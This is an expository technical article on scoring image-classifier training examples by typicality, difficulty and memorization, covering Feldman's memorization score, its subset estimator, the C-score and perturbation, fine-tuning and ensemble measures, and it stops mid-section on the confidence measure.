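# Scoring training examples by typicality, difficulty and memorization

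## What it means for a training example to be typical, difficult or memorized

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "chair" or "not a chair". A training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match a collection of labelled pictures. Some of these pictures resemble hundreds of others, and the classifier would get them right even if they had been left out of the collection, while others resemble almost nothing else in it, and the classifier gets them right, if at all, by fitting each one individually. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed many scores that place each training example between these two extremes, under names like typicality, difficulty, consistency and memorization.

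*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses chairs to illustrate the range from typical to atypical examples. A generic chair has many close neighbours in the data, all labelled "chair". A rocking chair has a few, which lie away from most other chairs. The iron throne, a seat of swords from the television series *Game of Thrones*, may have none. A classifier trained on a random sample of pictures that excludes all three will probably get the generic chair right even if the sample is small, and the iron throne wrong even if the sample is large. Whether it gets the rocking chair right depends on whether the sample includes other rocking chairs. If the iron throne is added to the training set, a large network will usually learn to call it a chair, but will rely almost entirely on that one picture's label to do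 so.

English verbs have the same structure, as Jiang and colleagues point out. "Kick" and "kiss" follow a rule, "sing" and "ring" share a smaller pattern, and learners have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". Children who have learned the rule often start to say "goed". Similarly, models trained on more data do worse on some ambiguous images, because regularities in the rest of the data lead them towards the wrong label.

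### Training, testing and comparing rankings

A training example is a pair, an input $x$ and a label $y$. The label is whatever somebody attached to the picture, and it may be wrong. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with a large number of adjustable parameters $\theta$, also called weights, and a loss $L$ measures how badly its output disagrees with the label. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of work on memorization, write training as a search for the parameters with the smallest total loss over the $n$ examples:

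$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

At each small step of the search, the procedure takes a handful of examples and computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One of the later scores uses a gradient with respect to the pixels of the input instead, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run may last for many epochs. A copy of the parameters saved during a run is a checkpoint. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Several of the scores are therefore probabilities over many runs.

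A model's accuracy on its training set is a poor guide to its quality, so researchers test it on held-out examples, which it did not train on. The difference between training and test performance is called the generalization gap.

The scores come in different units, such as probabilities and counts of epochs, so researchers compare them using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the examples. It is 1 when two scores give the same order, −1 when one order reverses the other, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the fraction of pairs of examples that both scores put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. If one score ranks four images A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, then $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.67, so a $\rho$ from one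 paper is not comparable with a $\tau$ from another. Even when two scores are highly correlated over a whole dataset, they can rank particular images very differently.

Five image collections account for most of the experiments. MNIST holds small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a replacement in the same format, with 70,000 pictures of fashion products in 10 categories. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton created, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, with only 600 per class. ImageNet is much larger, and experiments generally use a version with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

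### Four properties that people run together

An example is typical if the dataset contains many similar examples with the same label. Typicality is a property of the data and depends on what counts as similar. An example is easy if a model gets it right early in training, or reliably across many runs, so difficulty is a property of learning. A model memorizes an example if it predicts the label given in the dataset, even a wrong one, only because the example was in its training set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines this counterfactually: the trained model predicts the label, but a model trained on everything except that example probably would not. An example is mislabelled if its label is wrong for the picture, which can be established without a model.

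These properties tend to go together, and the reason may be how training works. Similar examples with the same label produce gradients that point in similar directions, so each training step on one of them helps the others. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that the gradients from wrongly labelled examples tend to cancel each other out early in training. A model therefore gets typical examples right early and doesn't need to memorize them, while training on the rest of the data helps little with rare and mislabelled ones. But an example can have one of these properties without the others that usually accompany it.

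Some memorized examples are correctly labelled, such as the iron throne. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found others in the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, including a shirt that looks like a dress. Their models labelled it with high confidence, even though other measures marked it as an outlier. They call such cases "memorized exceptions" because, they reason, a model could hardly have become so confident about them without memorizing them. The same group also contains images that are ambiguous or plainly mislabelled, so a memorized exception is not necessarily a correctly labelled one.

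A learner doesn't necessarily have to memorize mislabelled examples. If someone labels a generic chair "not a chair", thousands of other chairs contradict that label. Feldman argues that a learner can infer the true label from those other chairs, and that memorizing the false one is unnecessary and may do harm. But if the mislabelled picture is the only one of its kind, no other examples show that its label is wrong, so a learner can't statistically distinguish it from a rare picture with a correct label.

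Atypical examples can also be easy. Some people write the digit 1 with a serif and a base line. Carlini and colleagues found all of these 1s in the MNIST training set by looking for digits that score badly under a form of training designed to hide the influence of any small group of examples, but score well on other measures. They call this kind of group an "uncommon submode". Its examples are rare, but an ordinary network classifies them well.

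Models don't always memorize difficult examples. A photograph so blurred that a model misclassifies it with or without training on it is very difficult, but the model has not memorized its label. Usynin and colleagues call sample difficulty "arguably ill-defined" because a model can fit an example poorly for several unrelated reasons: the example has rare features, the image quality is bad, or the source does not match the task. "Easy" is also hard to define. Carlini and colleagues found that models classify MNIST 1s with very high confidence, but that a small change to the pixels is enough to turn a 1 into another digit.

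The distinction between rare and mislabelled examples probably matters most in practice, because most rankings place both kinds at the same end. Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked examples from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Test performance improved at first, as they removed mislabelled examples, but got worse after roughly 10,000 removals because they were then removing unusual digits with correct labels.

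Memorization is also easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new data as it fits its training set more closely. Several older papers measured memorization by the generalization gap. Feldman shows that the average memorization over a training set equals this gap, in expectation over the choice of dataset, but the average doesn't identify which examples account for it. Usynin and colleagues treat memorization and overfitting as distinct, partly because memorizing particular examples can improve performance on new data.

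### Memorizing a label and reproducing an example

A classifier returns only a label, and in Feldman's sense it memorizes the link between one picture and one label. Language models and image generators can output whole passages or pictures, so memorization in these models is closer to the everyday sense of being able to recite a text. When people say that such a model has memorized its training data, they usually mean that it can reproduce some of it nearly word for word or pixel for pixel.

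A famous quotation can be memorized in the first sense and hardly at all in the second. Usynin and colleagues report that a generative model becomes more likely to reproduce a text the more often it has seen that text in training. Measures based on leaving an example out are lower for text that is repeated many times, because removing one copy changes little when others remain. Unless the context is a generative model, "memorized" here refers to labels.

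### From prototypes to random labels

Attempts to pick out representative examples predate deep learning. Carlini and colleagues trace them back at least to 1992, when Jianping Zhang selected typical instances by comparing their similarity to their own concept with their similarity to other concepts. In 2011, Bien and Tibshirani described prototypes as a small set of samples that can stand in for the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues chose prototypes in 2016 by how closely they matched the distribution of the data, which requires a suitable mathematical measure of similarity. Li and colleagues avoided this requirement in 2017 by building a layer of prototypes into the network, which meant changing its architecture. Stock and Cisse's method, from the same year, was closer to the later scores. They took an ordinary trained network, counted how many small adversarial steps it took to push each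 image into another class, and treated the images that needed the most steps as the most prototypical.

Most of this work was about summarizing a dataset or explaining a model, and the question of memorization came from elsewhere. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing its labels with random ones, which had no relation to the images. With the true labels, one of the networks, a small version of Inception, reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy without data augmentation or weight decay (two common safeguards against overfitting). With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, with a million random labels in 1,000 classes, training accuracy was still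 95.20%. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

The result was hard to reconcile with the standard explanation of why networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reasons that if these networks could in effect express only simple rules, they should have failed to fit random labels, and the training error should have been high. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the result rules out most attempts to explain generalization from the architecture alone. It does not show that networks cannot generalize. The behaviour is also not unique to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives linear regression and even a simple polynomial as examples of models that can fit noise perfectly and still predict well on structured data.

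In the experiment most relevant to scoring examples, Zhang and colleagues randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with the fraction of random labels. So a single network can learn whatever pattern remains while fitting the noisy examples individually. This raises the question of which real examples a network fits individually in an ordinary dataset, where no labels have been randomized.

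In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time or wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, error rates differed between examples by no more than chance would produce. This contrast is good evidence that networks don't simply store real data example by example. However, an error rate after one epoch measures difficulty, and the experiment did not establish which individual labels a fully trained network had memorized. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated memorization directly, by how much including an example in training raised the probability of classifying it correctly. The estimated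 increase was at least 0.3 for about 32% of ImageNet's training examples. The examples with the highest values were a mixture of atypical pictures, outliers and labelling errors.

### What the scores are for, and where the evidence comes from

The simplest use of these scores is auditing a dataset. A person can't check a million photographs but can check the thousand that a score ranks lowest, where wrong labels tend to turn up. Scores can also help explain a difference in accuracy between models. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a model trained to protect privacy that appears worse than an ordinary one. If its extra errors all fall on uncommon submodes, it may be doing worse because it did not memorize rare examples, which a single accuracy figure would not reveal. Feldman argues that limiting memorization also reduces accuracy more for the less frequent groups in a population.

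The methods differ in what they observe. The most direct method trains many models on random parts of the dataset and measures how often the models that lacked an example still label it correctly. The memorization score and Jiang and colleagues' consistency score are both based on this method, which takes a great deal of computing. A second group of methods may perturb the image until the model's predicted label changes, continue training the model on other data, remove some of its weights, or check whether models of different sizes agree.

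Monitoring a single training run takes even less compute. The run can be used to record when the model first predicts each example correctly, whether it later gets that example wrong, and how the gradients change between checkpoints. But every example stays in the training set throughout, so this record cannot directly show what the model would have done without a given example. Linking the record to memorization requires comparing it with the scores that take more compute.

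## Scores from retraining models without the example

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a training example is to retrain without it and check whether the new model still predicts the example's label. Feldman's memorization score is how much accuracy on an example drops when it is removed from the training set. The C-score of Jiang and colleagues uses only models that never trained on the example, and averages their accuracy on it over training sets of different sizes.

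### The memorization score

Suppose a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ runs on a training set $S$ and produces a model $h$. Feldman's definition, as Feldman and Zhang restate it, is

$$\operatorname{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on all of } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without example } i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. A score of 0 means that training on the example doesn't change how often models get it right, and a score of 1 means that models always get it right when they train on it and never when they don't. The score depends on the dataset and the training procedure, so the same picture can have different scores in different datasets.

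"Right" here means matching the label in the dataset, even when that label is wrong. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A model that trains on it can fit the label and predict "chair". A model that trains without it will probably predict "cat", which counts as an error, so the memorization score is high. They describe the score as a measure of an example's influence on itself. Feldman and Zhang also use the same subtraction to measure how much one picture affects the prediction for another, which lets them test whether memorizing rare examples improves accuracy.

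Measuring the score exactly would take an enormous amount of computing. Each example needs its own retrained models, because a model trained without one example doesn't show what would happen without another. Each example also needs more than one retrained model, because two models trained on the same data can classify a picture differently. Estimating a probability with a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, so scoring all $n$ examples takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. With 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that is about 5 million runs.

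Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-100 for 160 epochs. Each epoch took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor (GPU), so each model took about four hours. At that rate, 5 million runs would take one GPU more than 2,000 years. Carlini and colleagues had searched MNIST, a small dataset of digits, for individual training examples that affect individual test examples, but found none. Feldman and Zhang later found 35 such pairs with an estimator that needs less computation. They take the earlier failure as confirmation that leaving out one example at a time is infeasible even on MNIST.

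### Estimating the score from random subsets

The cheaper estimator leaves out many examples at once. A model that trains on a random 70% of the data can serve as the "without" model for every example in the other 30%, and as a "with" model for every example in its own 70%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples. Feldman and Zhang set $m$ to 70% of $n$, and drew 4,000 subsets for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.
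2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. Run every model on every picture in the full training set and record whether its answer matches the label.
4. For each picture, sort the models into those that trained on it and those that did not, and compute the accuracy of each group on that picture.
5. Subtract the accuracy of the models that did not train on it from the accuracy of those that did.

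If $I_k$ is the set of examples in the $k$-th subset and $h_k$ is the model that trained on it, the estimate is

$$\widetilde{\operatorname{mem}}_m(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr_{k}[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_{k}[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k]$$

The two groups of models also differ in which other examples they trained on. But the subsets are random, so these differences average out over many models, as differences between patients do in a randomized trial.

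The number of models no longer depends on the number of examples: the same 2,000 models give a score for every one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of an estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the smaller of the fraction of examples included and the fraction left out. With $t = 2{,}000$ and $p = 0.3$, the bound is about 0.0024, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05. The real error is usually smaller, because models tend to agree about most pictures and there is then less random variation to average out.

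The 70% figure is a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the original definition, in which only one example is missing. But if each subset held 99% of the data, only about 20 of 2,000 models would lack any given picture, too few to measure accuracy reliably. The estimator therefore differs slightly from Feldman's score. It measures how much a model memorizes an example, on average, when it trains on a random 70% of the data. At 50%, this quantity is closely related to the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a member contributes, on average, to the groups it could join.

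### A worked example

Suppose someone trains 2,000 models on random 70% subsets. About 1,400 of them train on any given picture and about 600 do not. The table applies the estimator to three imaginary pictures, all labeled "chair".

| Picture | Accuracy of the 1,400 models that trained on it | Accuracy of the 600 that did not | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic chair | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
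| A chair of a rare design | 99% | 30% | 0.69 |
| A cat, mislabelled | 98% | 1% | 0.97 |

For the rare chair, 1,386 of the 1,400 models that trained on it classify it correctly, as do 180 of the 600 that did not. The score is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.02. The 30% might come from subsets that happened to include a few similar chairs, enough for a model to recognise this one. A rare picture with no similar pictures in the dataset, like the iron throne, could score as high as the mislabelled cat, so a score near 1 doesn't show whether a label is wrong.

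### Memorization and held-out accuracy

In all three rows, the memorization score is close to one minus the accuracy of the models that did not train on the picture. This follows from the definition. Write $a$ for the accuracy of models that trained on the picture and $b$ for the accuracy of those that did not. Then

$$\operatorname{mem} = a - b = (1 - b) - (1 - a)$$

The quantity $1 - a$ is the error rate on the picture among models that trained on it. If training fits almost every example, $1 - a$ is close to zero, so the memorization score almost equals $1 - b$. For the rare chair, $1 - b$ is 0.70 and the score is 0.69. Feldman and Zhang similarly note that, at a fixed training set size, the score of Jiang and colleagues is typically one minus their own memorization estimate.

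One minus the held-out accuracy is a poor approximation of the memorization score for examples that models cannot fit. Suppose 20% of models classify a badly blurred photograph correctly when it is in their training set, and 15% do when it is not. Its memorization score is only 0.05, but one minus its held-out accuracy is 0.85. Stopping training early, or using a network that is too small for its data, creates the same kind of gap for many examples at once. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) reports a network whose training accuracy on ImageNet levelled off at roughly 93%. For a network like that, the two quantities would differ by about 0.07 on average, and by much more for the examples it failed to fit.

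Becker and colleagues also use the connection with held-out accuracy to criticise the memorization score. They think the score really measures whether a model can generalize to a picture from the rest of the data, and they compare it to a validation set with a single example. They propose instead to give every training picture a second, random label and train a small extra output layer to predict this label from the network's internal features. Only the extra layer learns from the random labels, so it can succeed only if the features contain details that identify individual pictures.

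On CIFAR-100, they averaged each picture's success rate over 50 training runs and found a correlation of only 0.08 with the memorization score. Noise doesn't explain this, since repeated estimates of their own measure correlated with each other at about 0.9. A more likely explanation is that a network can store enough detail about a photograph of a generic chair to identify that exact photograph, without needing the detail to classify it as a chair. The criticism is therefore right that the memorization score misses some of what a network retains about a picture. The score measures only whether predicting the label depended on having that picture in the training set, which is all that Feldman's definition covers.

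That definition can miss memorized examples that have near-duplicates, which are numerous in CIFAR-100. According to Becker and colleagues, if two very similar pictures of the same class resemble nothing else in the data, neither gets a high score, even if the network has memorized both, because a model trained without one can still learn the label from the other. The subset estimator reduces this problem a little. Suppose that models label one of the pictures correctly whenever they have trained on at least one of the pair, and never otherwise. Under exact leave-one-out retraining, its twin is always present, so its score is 0. With 70% subsets, the twin is missing from about 30% of the models that lack the picture, so the estimate is about 0.3. That is just above the 0.25 that Feldman and Zhang treat as significant memorization, but far below the score of 1 that the picture would have without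 its twin.

### The consistency profile and the C-score

The accuracy $b$ depends on how much data the models had. Some pictures are easy to label after training on a small sample, while others need nearly the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues record this as a curve, the consistency profile. For a picture $x$ with label $y$ and a training set $D$ of $n$ examples from the distribution $\mathcal{P}$, it is

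$$C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \overset{n}{\sim} \mathcal{P}}\left[\Pr\left(f(x; D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y\right)\right]$$

Here $f(\cdot\,; D)$ is a model trained on $D$, and the formula removes $(x,y)$ from $D$ so that the picture is always a held-out example. With $n = 0$ the model can only guess. As $n$ grows, the curve for a generic chair rises almost at once, the curve for a rocking chair rises later, and the curve for the iron throne may never rise. Each picture's curve is its consistency profile, and the average of these profiles over all pictures is the ordinary learning curve, which shows how test accuracy grows with the amount of training data.

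The C-score is the average height of a picture's curve:

$$\hat{C}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\left[\hat{C}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}},n}(x,y)\right]$$

The hats mark estimates from an available dataset $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, since nobody can sample from the true distribution of all pictures. A high C-score means models need little data to classify the picture correctly, and a low one means they need a lot or never succeed.

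Estimating every point of every curve separately, with 1,000 models for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures at each possible training set size, would have required Jiang and colleagues to train more than 2 trillion models. To make the task feasible, they measured accuracy at only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data in steps of 10%, and interpolated between them, since accuracy hardly changes when the training set grows by a few pictures. They also reused each model for all of its held-out examples, building on the subset method of Feldman and Zhang.

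A model that trains on 30% of CIFAR-10, for instance, uses 15,000 pictures and can be tested on the other 35,000. A picture's estimated accuracy at that size is its average accuracy across the models that did not train on it. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 models at each of nine ratios, 18,000 in all. Each picture was held out from about 1,800 models at the 10% ratio but only about 200 at the 90% ratio, so the estimates are noisiest for the largest training sets.

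Varying the size of the training set separates pictures that score alike at a single size. For example, models might almost always get two pictures right after training on 70% of the data, but get one right more often than the other after training on less.

| Share of data used for training | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
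| Generic chair | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Rocking chair | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

At 70%, both pictures have a held-out accuracy of 0.98, so if models trained on them fit both, each has a memorization score of about 0.02. Their C-scores are 0.97 and 0.72, because models need much more data to recognise the rocking chair. Since the C-score is an average, it doesn't show how accuracy changes with training-set size. A picture that half the models get right at every size has the same C-score as one that no model gets right below the middle size, half get right at the middle size, and all get right above it.

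### When one ratio can stand in for the average

Training models at nine ratios took too much compute for ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang trained each ImageNet model for 100 epochs and report that an epoch took about half an hour on eight GPUs. At that rate, 2,000 models take about 800,000 GPU-hours, or more than 90 years on a single GPU. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for a single ratio that ranks examples in nearly the same order as the full C-score.

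They tested this on the three datasets for which they had all nine ratios, computing the rank correlation between the accuracies at each ratio and the C-score. The ratio with the highest correlation was 10% for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100. A single ratio can work because a ranking uses only the order of the examples. If one example has higher accuracy than another at every ratio, the two will be in the right order at any ratio, as long as their accuracies aren't both close to 0% or both close to 100%.

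This bunching also explains why the best ratio rises with the difficulty of the dataset. Models trained on too little data for the task get most pictures wrong, which makes moderately regular pictures hard to tell from true exceptions. With training sets that are very large for the task, models get almost everything right, and the differences among the easier pictures disappear. The most informative size is in between, where only some pictures have become easy. For MNIST, 10% of the data is about 600 examples of each digit, already enough for a network to learn the common ways of writing it. For CIFAR-100, 10% is only 50 examples per class. Jiang and colleagues similarly explain the trend by saying that a network needs a greater variety of examples before it generalizes on harder datasets.

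For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 ResNet-50 models on random subsets containing 70% of the training data. The choice of 70% extends the trend from the smaller datasets to a harder one. They had no full C-score for ImageNet, so it is unknown how closely the 70% ranking matches the nine-ratio average there. Feldman and Zhang also used 70%, so the ImageNet C-scores are close to one minus the memorization scores for examples that the models fit when trained on them.

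Using one ratio instead of nine only slightly reduces the number of models needed for a reliable ranking. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing scores from small batches of models with scores from a separate set of 1,000 models per ratio. With all nine ratios, 64 models per ratio, or 576 in total, gave a good correlation. With a single ratio, they needed 512 models for a correlation above 0.95. Both totals are far below the 18,000 models they had trained, though the full set did make the scores extremely stable, with a correlation of 0.9996 between rankings from two separate halves.

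### What lies at the bottom of the ranking

The highest-ranked ImageNet pictures in many classes are close-up, centred photographs of a typical example of the object. In the lowest-ranked pictures, the object is often barely visible, or a person could identify it only from the rest of the scene. Jiang and colleagues looked at some of the lowest-ranked CIFAR pictures and sorted them into three kinds. Some appear to be mislabelled. Others are ambiguous, because their contents are hard to make out or look like another class. The rest are correctly labelled but show the object in an unusual form, such as a forest on fire or a bottle lying on its side.

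Classes differ in how many such pictures they contain. The ImageNet class "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, consists mostly of similar pictures with high scores, while "projectile" covers a wide variety of objects. Most classes have a large group of regular pictures and a smaller number of rare or ambiguous ones.

Even when they train on 90% of the data, models get some of the lowest-ranked pictures right less often than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This happens because a model applies what it has learned from other pictures, and if those pictures point to a different label, it will predict that label nearly every time. With the mislabelled cat, more training data makes a model better at recognising cats and so less likely to answer "chair". The ambiguous pictures on which Jiang and colleagues saw models get worse with more data are similar. Accuracy below chance is therefore evidence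 that other examples contradict the label, whereas accuracy near chance could mean that the model has learned nothing relevant.

Whether a picture scores low depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the picture itself. Jiang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 training pictures by C-score and kept only about 400 from each group, which removed most of the examples that supported the regular pictures. A network trained on this smaller set learned the high-scoring groups more slowly than before and the low-scoring groups faster, and many of the groups' learning curves overlapped. The highest and lowest groups stayed clearly apart, possibly because the most regular pictures all look alike while outliers differ from one another in many ways. The score also depends on the model. A picture with a red lake and a purple forest would usually be an outlier, but it could be regular for a model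 that works in greyscale.

### Cutting the cost

Reusing published scores takes the least computation. Feldman and Zhang published scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Jiang and colleagues published theirs for both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the CIFAR-100 scores from the original 4,000 models to test a new geometric measure. But published scores don't cover new datasets, and they depend on the networks used to compute them.

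Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only part of the network. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and trained only a new final layer on each 70% subset. This was 720 times faster, but it failed to find the memorized examples. Only 38 training pictures had a memorization estimate above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features had been learned from every picture, so they still reflected the pictures that each subset left out. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in these features and not in the final layer.

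One can also train fewer models and score fewer examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models, each on 80% of 40,000 examples, and computed scores only for the rare occurrences of one digit. Each example was left out of only about 20 models, so an estimate of accuracy without it would be very rough. The paper instead compared the loss with and without the example. Unlike differences between probabilities, these scores have no upper limit. They averaged 2.41 and reached 80.38, so a few extreme values can dominate the average.

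Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, went further and removed all the hardest examples together. They trained networks to detect prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue, one in infrared and one in ordinary colour after a standard stain. They wanted to know which kind of image led to more memorization, so they needed only an average for each. From 9,639 image patches they made 15 random divisions into training and test sets, keeping each patient's patches together. In each training set they ranked the patches by a combination of seven difficulty measures, including learning speed, forgetting events and variance of gradients. They then removed the hardest 5%, retrained, and measured how far accuracy fell on the removed patches. If $a_k$ is the accuracy on the hardest 5% of the $k$-th training set when the network trains on those patches, and $b_k$ is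 its accuracy on the same patches when it doesn't, their estimate is the average drop over the 15 divisions:

$$MT_H \approx \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} (a_k - b_k)$$

This takes one extra round of training per division instead of training thousands of models. Oh and colleagues found 4.9% more memorization with the stained images. With the infrared images, removing the hardest patches raised test accuracy by 2.36%, which they attribute to removing misleading patterns that many patches shared.

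The saving depends on the difficulty measures picking out the examples that a network memorizes, although all of them are proxies that take little compute and none involves retraining. Oh and colleagues also assume that the other 95% of patches are either not memorized or memorized about equally in both kinds of image. Finally, the hardest examples must not help the network learn one another. If three unusual tumours look alike, a network trained without one of them can still learn from the other two, but a network trained without all three may fail on each. The drop in accuracy then overstates how much any single one was memorized. Random subsets rarely remove a whole group like this, but a difficulty ranking may place the entire group in the top 5%. Oh and colleagues recognise this problem and combine seven measures partly to reduce it, since any single measure might concentrate on one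 kind of tissue.

Their networks also never fitted the hard patches well. Training stopped before the loss reached zero, and accuracy on the hardest 5% was low even when those patches were in the training set. One minus the held-out accuracy would therefore have greatly overstated memorization, so the comparison with models trained on the patches was essential. The method gives one score for each kind of image, not for each patch. To score individual examples with little compute, researchers generally use proxies from a single training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), for example, uses each example's average loss over training.

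## Scores from altering the model or comparing several models

Retraining without an example measures memorization directly, but it can take thousands of models. The five measures of Carlini and colleagues take far fewer. Each ranks a dataset's images from outliers, which have little support from similar images, to well-represented examples, which have a lot. Carlini and colleagues left "well-represented" loosely defined to see where several plausible definitions agree and conflict. They tried and rejected two other measures. The size of the loss gradient on a trained model varied too much from one model to the next, and the order in which a model learned the examples changed with its architecture.

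### The smallest change that alters the label

A small, carefully chosen change to an image's pixels can make a network predict a different label, even if a person would hardly notice the change. An image that closely resembles others of its class should be far from the boundary with any other class, so altering its label should take a larger change. For an image $x$, the measure is the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that alters the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

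$$\text{adv}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + \delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Stock and Cisse had counted the steps that a simple attack needed to change the label. Measuring the distance is generally more accurate, but it is on average 10 to 100 times slower. The search may also miss the smallest perturbation, so the result is an upper bound on the distance.

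The distance to the boundary depends on the model's sensitivity to the pixels as well as its confidence. Suppose the score for the winning label is 10 points ahead of the next one, and each unit of perturbation can cut that lead by 5. The boundary is then 2 units away. If the lead is 20 points but each unit can cut it by 20, the boundary is only 1 unit away, even though the model is more confident. Something like this probably explains why the 1s in MNIST are so easy to turn into other digits, even though the models are confident about them.

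### The effect of fine-tuning on held-out images

If an image has many similar images in the data, a model should treat it the same whether or not it trains on that image. To test this without retraining from scratch, Carlini and colleagues train a model on one part of the data as usual. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training from the existing weights, on a separate held-out part. The fine-tuning uses a smaller learning rate and goes on until the training loss stops falling. The measure is how much the model's output changes for an image in the original part. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to label $k$ before fine-tuning and $q_k$ the probability afterwards, the change is

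$$\text{ret}(x) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k) \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This quantity is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that the exact choice of divergence isn't important. With only two labels, an image whose probability of "chair" falls from 0.99 to 0.98 scores about 0.007, and one whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 scores about 0.89. The second image is more of an outlier because the probability of its label fell further once the model stopped training on it.

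Fine-tuning is essential because Carlini and colleagues found that the randomness of training from scratch made the rankings unstable. But the fine-tuned model has already seen the image, so the measure can't show what a model would have predicted without it. The measure also only makes sense for images in the original training set, so to score the test images, Carlini and colleagues trained on the test set and fine-tuned on the usual training set.

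The fine-tuning measure correlates strongly with the perturbation measure on the three smaller datasets. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both measures reflect an image's distance from the boundary between classes, since a perturbation moves the image and fine-tuning moves the boundary. They propose using the fine-tuning measure for tasks such as generating text, where a small perturbation is hard to define.

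### Disagreement and confidence in an ensemble

An ensemble is a collection of models trained for the same task. A well-represented example should be easy for all of them to learn, so their outputs should agree. With $N$ models, Carlini and colleagues average the disagreement over all pairs:

$$\text{agr}(x) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JS}\left(f_{\theta_i}(x), f_{\theta_j}(x)\right)$$

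The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, it is

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

It is 0 when the models give identical probabilities and 1 when each is certain of a different label. A low average therefore means the image is well represented.

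Models should also be confident about well-represented examples. The confidence measure takes the highest probability that each model gives to any label, and averages it over the ensemble:

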